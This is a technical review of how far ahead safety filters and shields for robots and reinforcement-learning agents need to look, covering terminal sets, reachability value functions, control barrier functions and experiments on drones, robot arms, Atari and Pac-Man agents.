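Gatekeeper's advantage depends on knowing what the planner will do. If the backup policy would fail if started now, safety depends on the planner's next actions matching the simulation. The filter must therefore be able to simulate the planner, and to keep the machine on the simulated path if the real planner departs from it. Model predictive shielding needs to predict the planner only one interval ahead. Gatekeeper behaves almost exactly like model predictive shielding if its search horizon is too short or it tries too few switching times. In the hallway,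 testing the switching times sequentially took about 11 milliseconds, while testing them all in parallel took 1.3 milliseconds, about the same as model predictive shielding.

The backup policy limits how well each of the three filters works. Li and colleagues tested two learned policies on a pendulum, with a horizon of 25 steps of 0.05 seconds. They trained one to reach the terminal set as fast as possible, and the other to reach it without breaking a constraint on the way. The set of states permitted with the second policy came very close to the theoretical maximum. The set permitted with the first was much smaller, because the fastest route to the terminal set can break a constraint.

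In their comparison, a method that searched over all plans by optimising the whole path permitted almost exactly the maximum set, but took 5.2 seconds per state on average and 42 at worst. With the learned policy, the average was 0.14 seconds. That is still nearly three times as long as one step of the pendulum model, so the filter would have to run faster to control a real pendulum at that rate.

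### Dropping the terminal set

A designer may not have a terminal set. A robot in unfamiliar surroundings would have to construct one as it moves, which *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes as a challenge. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) presents a filter for robots that know only the space they can currently sense. The filter guarantees safety only for a finite time, because a longer guarantee would generally need strong assumptions about what the robot will meet next. The paper adds that practitioners of model predictive control often omit the terminal set when it is hard to construct, and that their controllers remain highly effective.

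In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) derived a condition under which a filter can guarantee safety forever without a known terminal set. They start with a policy the designer chooses, such as braking, and a margin that measures how far the system is from failure. The margin is negative in the failure set.

Let M(x) be the smallest margin the system will ever have if it follows the policy from state x. If M(x) is zero or more, the policy keeps the system safe forever. Earlier work showed that M is a valid control barrier function, so a filter can keep the system safe by limiting how fast M falls. This is true for any policy, although a poor one makes the filter more restrictive.

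In practice, the filter uses M_T(x), the smallest margin in the first T seconds. If the margin falls below M_T after the simulation ends, M_T overstates the system's safety. Knoedler and colleagues prove that M_T is also a valid barrier function if, from every state where M_T is zero or more, the smallest margin of the whole future occurs within the first T seconds.

The toy car under full braking meets this condition if the simulation is long enough for the car to stop from top speed, because it is closest to the wall once it has stopped. In general, the condition holds if the policy brings the system to a safe steady state, or into some other controlled invariant set, within the simulated time. Such a set has to exist, and the designer needs to know how long the policy takes to reach it, but doesn't need to know where it is.

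Knoedler and colleagues tested the effect of T on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. It had to keep its handlebar within 54 degrees of upright and stay within a short stretch of ground while the planner demanded maximum acceleration. With T = 5 seconds, the filter overestimated the safe region, and the Segway broke its limits from states the filter counted as safe. With T = 10 seconds, the estimate was much closer to the true region. Increasing T to 30 seconds did not make the estimated region visibly smaller, so they concluded that 10 seconds was enough.

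The researchers found this horizon by trial. Unlike Rungger and Tabuada's stopping rule, the comparison is not a proof, because two regions that look the same on a plot may still differ slightly. The safety check also covered only 30 seconds of simulation.

A further test with disturbances included a predictive safety filter without a terminal set. On the Segway, this filter broke the constraints in every case. The result doesn't show how much the missing terminal set mattered, because the filter's model also ignored the disturbances.

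A longer horizon adds relatively little computing time to the barrier-function filter, which is one of its advantages. The filter simulates one policy for longer, but the optimisation problem it then solves stays the same size. For a predictive safety filter, computing time typically grows with the cube of the horizon, according to Knoedler and colleagues.

### Long horizons in model predictive control

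Researchers have long studied model predictive control without terminal constraints, mostly to learn when it still brings a system to a target and keeps it there, a property called stability. They usually find that it does if the horizon is long enough.

Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, show that proving stability can require a longer horizon than a controller needs in practice. In their example, a linear system with two variables, a controller with a three-step horizon typically brought the system to the target quickly. The standard test, which checks for enough progress at every step, failed from some starting points with this horizon but passed from all of them with a four-step horizon. When they checked progress over every two steps instead, they could prove stability with a three-step horizon.

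Pannek and Worthmann's results are of limited use to the designer of a safety filter because they rely on the assumption that every permitted state has an action leading to another permitted state. This assumption rules out irrecoverable states outside the failure set, but the main purpose of a longer lookahead is to detect such states. Pannek and Worthmann stress that a set with this property is hard to calculate.

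Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, review attempts to relax the assumption. One earlier result removes it but typically needs a very long horizon. Their own method, published in November 2026, requires the controller to work only in a small region around the target, and planning does not require knowing this region as a constraint.

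The controller plans N steps and then a tail of M further steps, and multiplies the cost of the tail by a weight λ. Let Ω be the small region in which planning M steps ahead is known to work. Two numbers describe it: every step outside Ω costs at least d, and a tail that starts outside Ω costs more than β before weighting. Perez and colleagues prove that if the cheapest plan is outside Ω after N steps, it was never inside Ω earlier. Such a plan must cost more than

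N·d + λβ.

If the lowest-cost plan from a state has a cost no higher than this, the plan must therefore be in Ω after N steps, although no constraint requires it. The researchers prove that the system stays in the set of such states, so the controller always has a valid plan, and that the system reaches the target.

A larger λ enlarges this set, but never beyond the states from which the system can reach Ω in N steps. A controller with the same N and Ω as its terminal set would permit all of those states. A larger λ also weakens the performance guarantee, because the total cost may be up to λ times the lowest possible. In the example, N was 10, M was 6 and λ ranged from about 1.3 to 10,000.

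These proofs rely on a cost that rises as the system moves away from its target. A safety filter instead minimises the change to the planner's action, and the planner may steer straight to the edge of the failure set. These results therefore can't be used to set the horizon of a filter without a terminal set. Such a filter needs a different argument, such as the condition of Knoedler and colleagues or a known limit on how long the system can delay an unavoidable failure.

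### Separate horizons for constraints and corrections

A predictive safety filter has a second horizon, easily confused with H, over which it minimises changes to the proposed actions. This horizon usually covers only the first action, while the constraints apply to all H steps of the plan. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) calls this standard version a "one-step" filter, although it checks a full path to a terminal set.

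Minimising only the first correction can make a machine shake. Suppose a planner steers a drone towards a boundary. The filter allows this until the last moment, then pushes the drone back. On the next step, the drone is slightly farther from the boundary, so the filter allows the planner to approach again. This rapid back-and-forth, called chattering, can also threaten safety, because the filter's model may be inaccurate when commands change so suddenly.

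Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the filter to minimise the corrections over the next M steps together:

|u_1 − p_1|² + 0.85·|u_2 − p_2|² + … + 0.85^(M−1)·|u_M − p_M|².

Here p_1 is the planner's current proposal, and p_2 to p_M are its next proposals, which the filter predicts by running the planner on the filter's model of the machine. With M = 1, this is the standard filter. Changing M does not affect the safety guarantee, because the constraints and the terminal set stay the same.

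The researchers tested the filter on a small quadrotor drone. The planner directed it to fly 1.5 metres to either side of a central point, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres and its speed below half a metre per second. The constraint horizon was ten steps, or 0.4 seconds, in every test. The drone oscillated near the boundary by an average of 16.3 centimetres with M = 1 and 3.6 centimetres with M = 10.

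The filter with M = 10 changed 194 of the 497 commands in a flight, compared with 76 for the standard filter, but its largest correction was about a third smaller. In simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, setting M to 10 increased the time for each decision by about 60%.

A simpler remedy is to penalise every sudden change of command. This also reduced the drone's chattering, but less than M = 10 did, and the filter changed 299 commands. In simulation, it also altered a rapid but safe motion that the other filters did not change. Looking further ahead at corrections avoids that problem, but the filter must be able to predict the planner. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that simulating the planner works for a learned policy, even one whose inner workings are unknown, but not for a human operator.

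## When can a one-step check replace long lookahead?

A one-step check can replace a long simulation if its test of the next state already accounts for the whole future. For example, the toy car's predictive filter needed only one step (H = 1) when its terminal set contained every recoverable state.

For the toy car, that test is d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, because v(v − 1)/2 is the car's stopping distance from speed v. At speed 5 and distance 14, holding the speed would bring the car to distance 9. It would then need 10 to stop, so the filter blocks the action. The simulating filter had to look five steps ahead to find the same crash.

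A one-step test gives lasting safety if the states that pass it form a controlled invariant set that contains no failure states. Such a test is hard to find for a machine more complicated than the toy car.

### Reachability value functions

Reachability analysis finds the most permissive test. It starts from a margin ℓ(x), which measures how far state x is from failure and is negative in the failure set. For the toy car, the margin is the distance d.

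Each possible sequence of actions from x has a smallest margin that ever occurs, and the value function V(x) is the largest of these minimums. If V(x) is zero or more, the system can stay safe forever, and if it is negative, failure is certain. Knoedler and colleagues' M(x) measures the same thing for one fixed policy instead of the best possible one.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the recursion that defines V when the system moves in steps:

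V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The worst margin occurs either now, when it is ℓ(x), or later, in which case the system's best option is to move to the next state with the highest value.

A designer can compute V by starting with V_0 = ℓ and applying the recursion repeatedly. After i rounds, V_i(x) is the best worst-case margin over the next i steps, so Rungger and Tabuada's set R_i contains exactly the states where V_i(x) ≥ 0. Each round extends the lookahead by one step for every state at once, so the long lookahead still takes place, but before the machine runs. If the system has a finite number of states, the values eventually stop changing.

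For the toy car, V = d − v(v − 1)/2, which is the distance left after full braking. At speed 5 and distance 9, the margin is 9, but the best next state, at speed 4 and distance 5, has a value of −1. V is the smaller of these two numbers, −1, so the car will crash.

At run time, the filter predicts the next state and looks up its value. It passes the proposed action if the value is zero or more, and otherwise substitutes the action that leads to the highest value. Wabersich and colleagues describe a continuous-time version that looks up the value of the present state and takes over when that value falls to a small threshold. With a threshold of zero, that filter intervenes only at the edge of the largest set it could protect. A system that moves in steps can cross that edge in a single step. The toy car still has a value of 4 at speed 5 and distance 14, but one more step at that speed lowers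 the value to −1, so its filter has to look up the next state.

### Shields from safety games

When other drivers or the weather can affect the outcome, the test has to hold however they behave. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) treat this as a game between the system and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses what the system observes and the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state.

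An algorithm solves the game in advance to find the winning region, which contains every state from which the system can win against any environment. All other states belong to the attractor of the failure set. At run time, the shield allows an action only if the next state is certain to be in the winning region.

Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank doesn't overflow immediately, but three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill it. The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It can do this with a one-step check because each of the game's 602 states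 records both the water level and how recently the valve moved.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always allows at least one action. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the designer's description, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

The guarantee holds only if that description covers everything the real environment can do. The description may also include behaviour that never occurs, so the shield blocks some harmless actions. For instance, if the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, the shield would still block opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the description allows for an inflow of 2 litres a second.

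### Control barrier functions

A designer who can accept a smaller safe set may be able to write down a test by hand. A control barrier function h is negative in the failure set and zero or more throughout a chosen safe set. The filter passes an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(state).

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the condition. The designer chooses a value of γ greater than 0 and at most 1. This γ is unrelated to the discount factor in earlier sections. With γ = 0.4, h may lose at most 40% of its value in one step. With γ = 1, the next state only has to be in the safe set.

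Suppose that every state in the safe set has at least one admissible action, meaning one that satisfies the condition. The proof that the system never leaves the set is then short:

- If the system is in the safe set, h(state) is zero or more. Since 1 − γ is also zero or more, so is their product.
- Any action that the filter passes therefore makes h(next state) zero or more, which puts the next state in the safe set.
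- The next state also has an admissible action, so the argument applies again at every later step.

Like the earlier guarantees, this one holds however far ahead the planner plans.

The reachability value function always satisfies the assumption. By the recursion, V(x) is at most the value of the best next state, so some action keeps V from falling, and that action is admissible for any γ. For the toy car, this action is braking. With h = V and γ = 1, the barrier condition is the exact test.

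A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier. Each step at speed 5 lowers the car's value by 5. With γ = 0.4, the filter allows this drop only if the value is at least 12.5, so it stops the car from holding speed 5 at distances below 22.5. The exact test allows the car to hold that speed down to a distance of 15.

### A barrier that ignores speed

The proof fails if some state in the safe set has no admissible action. Suppose the designer of the toy car's filter uses the distance alone, h = d, with γ = 0.4. At speed 5 and distance 14, the threshold is 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. Holding the speed leads to distance 9, so the filter allows it, even though the car can then no longer avoid the wall. At distance 9, the threshold is 5.4, but even full braking brings the car to distance 5, so the filter has no admissible action left.

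If the car's new speed is w, its next distance is d − w, and the barrier condition becomes

w ≤ γd.

The naive barrier therefore sets a speed limit that falls as the car approaches the wall. At speed 5 with γ = 0.4, the limit falls by 2 per step, but the brakes can reduce the speed by only 1.

With γ = 0.2 and a top speed of 5, the limit never falls by more than 1 per step. A car that starts within the limit can therefore always stay within it, so the naive barrier keeps it safe. But the filter is much more restrictive than the exact test. At distance 10, it allows a new speed of at most 2 instead of 4.

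The same problem arises with real machines. Wabersich and colleagues report that constructing a barrier function and checking that an admissible action always exists are difficult, especially when the machine's force is limited. Their hand-built barrier for the pendulum removed the rapid jumps in torque but protected a noticeably smaller set of states than reachability analysis did.

Barrier functions are popular partly because they need little computation at run time. For many machines, the filter only has to solve a small convex optimisation problem. Engineers have used such filters on a semi-trailer truck, legged robots and a racing drone that flew at 100 kilometres an hour using only its onboard computer.

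### The cost of looking ahead in advance

An exact value function takes a lot of computation to prepare. For the pendulum, which has two state variables, Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute to compute on a laptop, but each extra variable multiplies the number of points. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. At 100 points per variable, its grid would need 10^28 points. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that grid methods typically work for systems with fewer than six variables.

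The game-based shield reduces this computation by modeling only what affects safety. The water tank's shield, for example, does not model how much energy the heater uses. Another option is to train a neural network to approximate the value function, but the network may be wrong in some states, and the exact guarantee is then lost.

Tan and colleagues calculate how much error a learned barrier function can tolerate. In their method, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step without a failure, and the first failure ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, a recoverable state has a value of 100. A state from which the agent can delay failure for at most k steps has a value of at most 100 × (1 − 0.99^k). A threshold between these two values separates the two kinds of state, and subtracting that threshold from a state's value gives a valid barrier function.

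With a suitable threshold, the one-step check still works if the learned values are wrong by up to half the gap between the two kinds of state. That margin is about 45 if the system can delay an unavoidable failure for at most 10 steps, but only about 0.33 if it can delay failure for 500 steps. The check avoids a long simulation at run time, but it needs a far more accurate network when failure can be delayed for a long time.

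Good performance on a task is weak evidence that a learned barrier is valid. In one experiment, a network learned to balance a pole on a moving cart and scored an average of 493, compared with 500 for the best version. But its values satisfied the barrier conditions in only about 48% of states. Limiting the network's output to the range of possible values raised this to 75%.

### Learning the result of a long plan

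A predictive safety filter can also supply the training data. *Predictive control barrier functions* shows that the smallest total constraint violation any plan can achieve is a barrier function with the sign reversed, so zero means safe and a positive number means unsafe. But the filter has to optimise a whole plan to calculate this violation.

Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, trained a neural network to estimate the result of the long lookahead. To test a proposed action, their filter predicts one step and evaluates the network at the next state. The length of the original lookahead affects only the time needed to prepare the training data.

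One test of the method simulated a miniature race car driving among nine obstacles, with a plan of 50 steps of 0.02 seconds each. The original filter took an average of 500 milliseconds per decision. The new one took 0.26 milliseconds to approve an action and 37 milliseconds to calculate a replacement. Calculating a replacement still took longer than one 20-millisecond step, so the filter would have to be faster to control a real car at that rate.

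The car's planner had no information about the obstacles, but the filter steered the car safely past them from all five starting positions in the test. The researchers first had to compute about 12 million training examples, which took 20 hours on 48 processor cores even though the model had only five state variables.

The guarantee is weaker than for an exact barrier function. If the network's errors are small enough, the system moves towards the safe set and then stays near it, but it may go slightly outside.

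Errors can also make the filter intervene needlessly. The original function is zero throughout the safe set, so any positive error makes a safe state look unsafe. Didier and Zeilinger extended the function so that it is negative inside the set. In a pendulum test with deliberately crude networks, the extension reduced corrections inside the safe set from 9.3 to 3.5 times the size of the original filter's.

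### Spills and falling blocks

Some failures, such as a robot spilling sweets from an open bag, are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to define with positions and speeds. Nakamura and colleagues extended reachability analysis to these cases. They trained a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a set of numbers called a latent state and predicts how actions will change that state. They trained a second network to recognise failures in the latent state. They then used reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate the value function, so the robot did not have to fail in the real world during this training.

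In one simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. The researchers replayed a sequence of actions known to end badly. The value function became negative at step 14, when the red blocks had only begun to tip, while the failure detector raised the alarm at step 28, when they had fallen. The filter predicts just one step ahead before looking up the value function's output.

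The filter reduced the share of runs in which a red block fell from 36% to 20%, over 50 starting positions. The researchers also tested it on a real robot arm, with a policy that had learned to lift the bag of sweets by the wrong end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out.

The researchers checked the learned value function against an exact one on a simple simulated car with three state variables. The two agreed on whether a state was safe in about 98% of cases. The learned function misclassified an unsafe state as safe in 0.3% of cases, but even a rare error of this kind can let through a fatal action. The researchers stress that any assurance covers only what the two networks learned from their training data. When they trained the world model without any right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe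 if the car could escape only by turning right.

### Longer plans with and without a value function

If a value function already accounts for the distant future, a longer plan should add little safety. Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to carry a heavy load past an obstacle. They approximated the value function for its 14 state variables with a neural network, and compared three controllers:

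- Plain model predictive control avoids the obstacle only within its plan.
- The second controller adds the requirement that the plan end in a state the value function counts as safe.
- The third uses the plain controller as its planner, with a filter that consults the same value function at every step.

Each plan covered 6 to 15 steps of 0.04 seconds, while the task lasted 15 seconds. The table shows the share of 100 runs that had no collision.

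| Planning horizon (steps) | Plain control | Plan must end in a safe state | Plain control with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 70% | 81% | 83% |
| 10 | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| 12 | 83% | 84% | 90% |
| 15 | 84% | 88% | 82% |

Lengthening the plan from 6 to 15 steps raised the safety rate of plain control by 31 percentage points. The other two methods gained 8 and 2 points, which could be chance with 100 runs per setting. The value function helped most when plans were short, and with 15 steps plain control was about as safe as the filter.

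In theory, an exact value function would have kept the arm safe with any planning horizon, but the methods that used the learned one still failed in 10% to 20% of runs. The second controller's failures came mostly from the optimisation. In 72 of its 83 failures, the arm was still in a state that the value function classified as safe when the controller first failed to find a plan ending in such a state.

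On a real arm with a 12-step plan, the second controller avoided the obstacle in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 for the filter and 3 for plain control. Ten runs are too few to rank the methods precisely, but the filter's large advantage with short plans in simulation cannot be used to predict how much it will help on hardware.

### Intervening less by looking ahead

A one-step filter can be safe and still interfere more than necessary over time. A barrier-function filter makes the smallest change that is safe now, even if this forces it to make larger changes later. Wabersich and colleagues illustrate this with a planner that pushes a pendulum as hard as it can in alternating directions for six seconds. Their barrier filter repeatedly corrected the planner. An ideal filter that was given all the future commands overrode the planner for the first 1.8 seconds and then let every command through,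 with a far smaller total correction.

Autenrieb and colleagues approximate this foresight without simulating a long plan. They trained a neural network W to estimate the total correction that the filter will still have to make from a given state, measured as the sum of squared changes to the planner's commands. If the planner proposes p, the filter chooses the action u that minimises

|u − p|² + λδ²

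among the actions that satisfy the barrier condition. In their tests, δ is the amount by which |u − p|² + W(next state) exceeds W(state), or zero if it does not. A positive δ means that the action is likely to cost more in the long run than necessary, and λ sets how heavily the filter weighs this. The filter may therefore change a safe command to avoid a larger correction later.

The filter must still satisfy the barrier condition, though it can accept any value of δ. An error in W can therefore make the filter interfere more than necessary, but the safety proof still holds.

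In the test, a simulated drone flew past two spherical obstacles to a goal. Over 100 starting points not used in training, the average total correction fell from 200.5 with the ordinary barrier filter to 101.3 with the new one, a reduction of 49.5%. Two more networks, trained from different random starting values, gave reductions of 50.6% and 49.2%. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead reduced the total by 58%, but took 25 milliseconds per decision, compared with 3.3 for the new filter and 0.3 for the ordinary one.

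All of these filters, including the ordinary one, brought the drone safely to its goal from every starting point. The barrier condition already prevented collisions, so looking further ahead helped by making the filters interfere less. It may also have left more room for error. In one example, the drone's smallest clearance grew from 6 to 22 centimetres. That could matter if the model were inaccurate, but the tests assumed a perfect one.

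The savings also depend on the planner, because W estimates the corrections needed for one fixed planner. With a different planner, the estimates could be wrong and the savings could disappear, but the barrier condition would still keep the drone safe. The researchers also trained and tested W with the same two obstacles.

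## What have experiments on lookahead length found?

A filter that simulates a fixed number of steps has to look further ahead than the longest time the system can delay an unavoidable failure. Designers rarely know this time, so researchers have often picked one horizon and counted the violations that remained. A few have compared several horizons.

### Five steps ahead in Atari games

Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games and tested whether trained agents obeyed them. Because the games are deterministic, they started each one 30 times, with a different delay each time before the agent took over. A run counted as safe only if the agent never broke the property.

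Seven agents ran without a filter on every property, which makes 301 combinations, and all 30 runs were safe in only 72 of them. Every agent broke 24 of the properties. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but none reached a safety score of 50%.

The researchers then added their filter, the bounded-prescience shield, which uses the game itself to look for a safe path of H steps. The agents rank all their actions by preference, and the shield picks the highest-ranked action that begins a safe path. If no action does, it leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

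With the shield set to H = 5, two agents trained with the standard algorithms DQN and IQN obeyed the shallow properties, whose violations follow from recent actions, in every run and without retraining. Three steps were enough for the simplest properties. But with or without the shield, 26 of the 43 properties had no safe runs for the DQN agent, and 21 had none for the IQN agent.

The researchers blame the horizon in one case, Bowling, where the shield would need to look hundreds of frames ahead to keep the player from missing all the pins. They give no such explanation for the other properties, some of which may be impossible to obey for a whole game with any lookahead. The measure is also strict, since a shield could prevent most of the violations in a run and still score zero.

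The shielded agents scored only slightly more points than the unshielded ones. Giacobbe and Kroening suggest that this is why training for points had not removed the violations.

### The cost of each extra step

An Atari agent has 18 actions, so there are up to 18^5 = 1,889,568 five-step paths. A sixth step raises the number to 34 million. For 100 steps, which would still be too few for Bowling, the number has 126 digits.

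The shield usually avoids nearly all of this work. It first simulates the actions the agent would choose over the next five steps. If that path is safe, the search ends there. If not, the shield goes back and tries other actions until it finds a safe path. It also stores unsafe paths from one step to the next. Unsafe states are fairly rare, so the shield adds little computation as long as the agent behaves safely. The search takes longest when few or no safe paths exist, which is when the agent is in the most danger.

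The cost also grows quickly in a shield that calculates probabilities instead of searching for a safe path. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, combined uncertain sensor readings with written rules about danger. For example, if there is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, then accelerating is safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield does not veto risky actions, but makes the agent less likely to choose them:

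new probability = old probability × (safety of this action ÷ average safety of the agent's actions).

The researchers varied the lookahead in a game like Pac-Man, in which the agent collects stars while ghosts chase it. A shield that looks further ahead needs more sensors to detect more distant ghosts. The agent learned with the shield in place, and the table gives its score and total violations on normalised scales.

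| Lookahead | Sensors | Size of the compiled rules | Evaluation time | Score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 steps | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported | not reported |

Adding a second step of lookahead reduced violations by about a fifth, and adding a third reduced them by about an eighth. Each of these steps made evaluation roughly eight times slower, and a fourth made it another 41 times slower.

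### One simulated future per action

The amount of computation grows much more slowly if the filter simulates only one future for each candidate action. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) did this in *Towards an Ethical Robot* with a small wheeled robot that had to protect a person as well as itself. Their "consequence engine" ran alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It simulated the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby, and then scored the actions that the controller could choose.

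Unlike most safety filters, the engine also counted harm that the robot failed to prevent. In the researchers' example, a person is walking towards a hole. A safe outcome scores 0, a gentle collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If the robot stands still, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it moves into the person's path, both score 4. The robot moves into the person's path because it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. It considers its own safety only when all its actions are equally safe for the person.

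In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the person and drove towards a virtual hole that it could not detect. The engine ran every half second on a laptop that simulated events about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds in each cycle. The researchers used this to simulate about 30 actions for 10 seconds each, long enough for the robot to travel up to a metre. Each action was a move to one point on a grid, so the engine did not have to search through combinations of smaller movements. With the same computer, a lookahead of 20 seconds would have left time for about 15 actions.

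The robot intercepted the second robot in every run. The researchers then added a third robot to stand in for a second person, at the same distance from the hole. The first robot saved at least one of the others in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%.

The failures came from indecision. In one run, the engine detected danger to both robots after 5.7 seconds but favoured neither. The robot tried to save both, and by 10.5 seconds it could no longer save either. A longer lookahead would not have solved the problem, because the engine had predicted both falls nearly five seconds before the last chance passed. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, described another failed run as "really great dithering". When the robot did save one, it was because small differences in where and when the robots started had made the engine detect danger to one of them first.

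Later, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) examined how to formally verify the engine's choices. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) applied the idea to humanoid robots, again with a second robot in place of the human. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), that version sampled some of the possible actions instead of testing every point on a grid. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes a test in which two robots, each with its own engine, had to pass one another. Four times out of five they did so as pedestrians would, both stepping to their own left or both to their own right.

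### Sampling futures from a learned model

The Atari shield and the wheeled robot both used existing simulators. Latent shielding, a method by He and colleagues, replaces the simulator with a world model that the agent learns from its own experience. It samples 10 or 20 paths that begin with the proposed action and then follow the agent's policy, with a little random noise. If too many of these paths contain a predicted violation, the shield tries other actions.

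Latent shielding checks whether the agent's likely continuation is safe, whereas the Atari shield passes an action if any safe continuation exists. Latent shielding therefore spends no time on paths that the agent would never take, but it may block an action that has a safe continuation if the agent is unlikely to follow it.

He et al. compared the two shields in two simple settings. In the first, an agent moved around a grid and had to avoid certain squares, and the latent shield looked two steps ahead. In the second, a car had to drive up to the edge of a cliff without going over, and the latent shield looked six steps ahead. The car's controls sometimes stuck, so it repeated its previous action. The table gives averages per episode after training.

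| Setting | Measure | No shield | Latent shield | Atari-style shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Reward | 13,148 | 15,067 | 12,468 |
| Fixed grid | Violations | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Changing grid | Reward | 6,825 | 8,084 | 1,938 |
| Changing grid | Violations | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick half the time | Reward | 6.63 | 8.10 | 7.10 |
| Cliff, controls stick half the time | Violations | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

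In the grid tasks, the Atari-style shield prevented every violation, even during training, because it had access to the real simulator. The latent shield allowed some violations, but its agent collected more reward. In the cliff task, the two shields performed about equally well, although the Atari-style shield checked 1,024 paths at every step and the latent shield checked at most 20. When the controls stuck only a tenth of the time, no agent went over the cliff after training, and the unshielded agent collected the most reward.

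A learned model needs examples of violations before it can predict them. In the fixed grid, the agent with the latent shield still committed 1,262 violations during training, compared with 2,306 for the unshielded agent.

### Safety critics

Errors in a learned model build up with every simulated step, so Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, stopped the simulation after 15 steps. To account for later steps, they used a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the future cost of violations from a given state. It resembles the learned value functions that one-step filters use, but it assumes the agent will keep following its own policy rather than the safest possible one.

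A violation has a cost of C, and each step of delay multiplies this by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. A violation at step t therefore costs γ^(t−1)·C. The shield adds the predicted costs along the simulated path to the critic's estimate at the end. It counts the path as safe if the total is below

γ^(T−1)·C,

which is the cost of a violation at step T. The researchers set T to 30, or about two seconds of play, so the critic doubled the lookahead without any further simulation. The shield samples 512 paths and passes the action only if at least 99% of them count as safe. Otherwise, a second policy takes over, which the researchers trained only to avoid violations.

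The critic estimates an average cost, so it can hide a serious risk. With the researchers' γ of 0.999, the limit is about 97% of C. If the agent would commit a violation half the time from the end of a path, an accurate critic estimates the cost at no more than half of C. That is below the limit, so the path counts as safe.

In their later work on approximate model-based shielding, Goodall and Belardinelli calculated how accurate the learned model has to be. For the shield to estimate the probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε, their proof requires that the model's next-state probabilities be wrong by no more than ε/n in every state. With their values of ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the limit is 0.003, and doubling the lookahead would halve it. Training makes the model more accurate, but nothing guarantees that it will meet this limit.

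The experiments compared the DreamerV3 agent with and without the shield on five Atari games, over 10 million training steps.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
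| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Violations fell in every game, by 21% (Enduro) to 97% (Kung-Fu Master), and the best scores rose or stayed about the same. However, the researchers trained each agent only once per game, so chance could explain some of the differences. In their earlier test, the shield had lowered the best score in Seaquest from 11,400 to 7,040. In Enduro, two unshielded agents of other types committed fewer violations than the shielded one.

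The comparison also doesn't show how much the longer lookahead contributed, because the researchers did not test the shield with other horizons. They could not compare it with the original Atari shield either, because the original was too slow to use during training.

### Ten steps ahead of the ghosts

When chance affects what happens next, a shield can compare the risks of different actions over a limited number of steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) did this in Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. For each action, they calculated the lowest possible probability of being caught within ten steps.

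The shield looked only ten steps ahead, for three reasons. First, over an unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the player does, so it can't be used to choose between actions. Second, the model of the ghosts' behaviour was learned from observation, and errors in such a model grow with the horizon. Third, the shield can ignore any ghost too far away to reach the player within ten steps, which makes the calculation much smaller. Even so, the calculation for the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core.

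The shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

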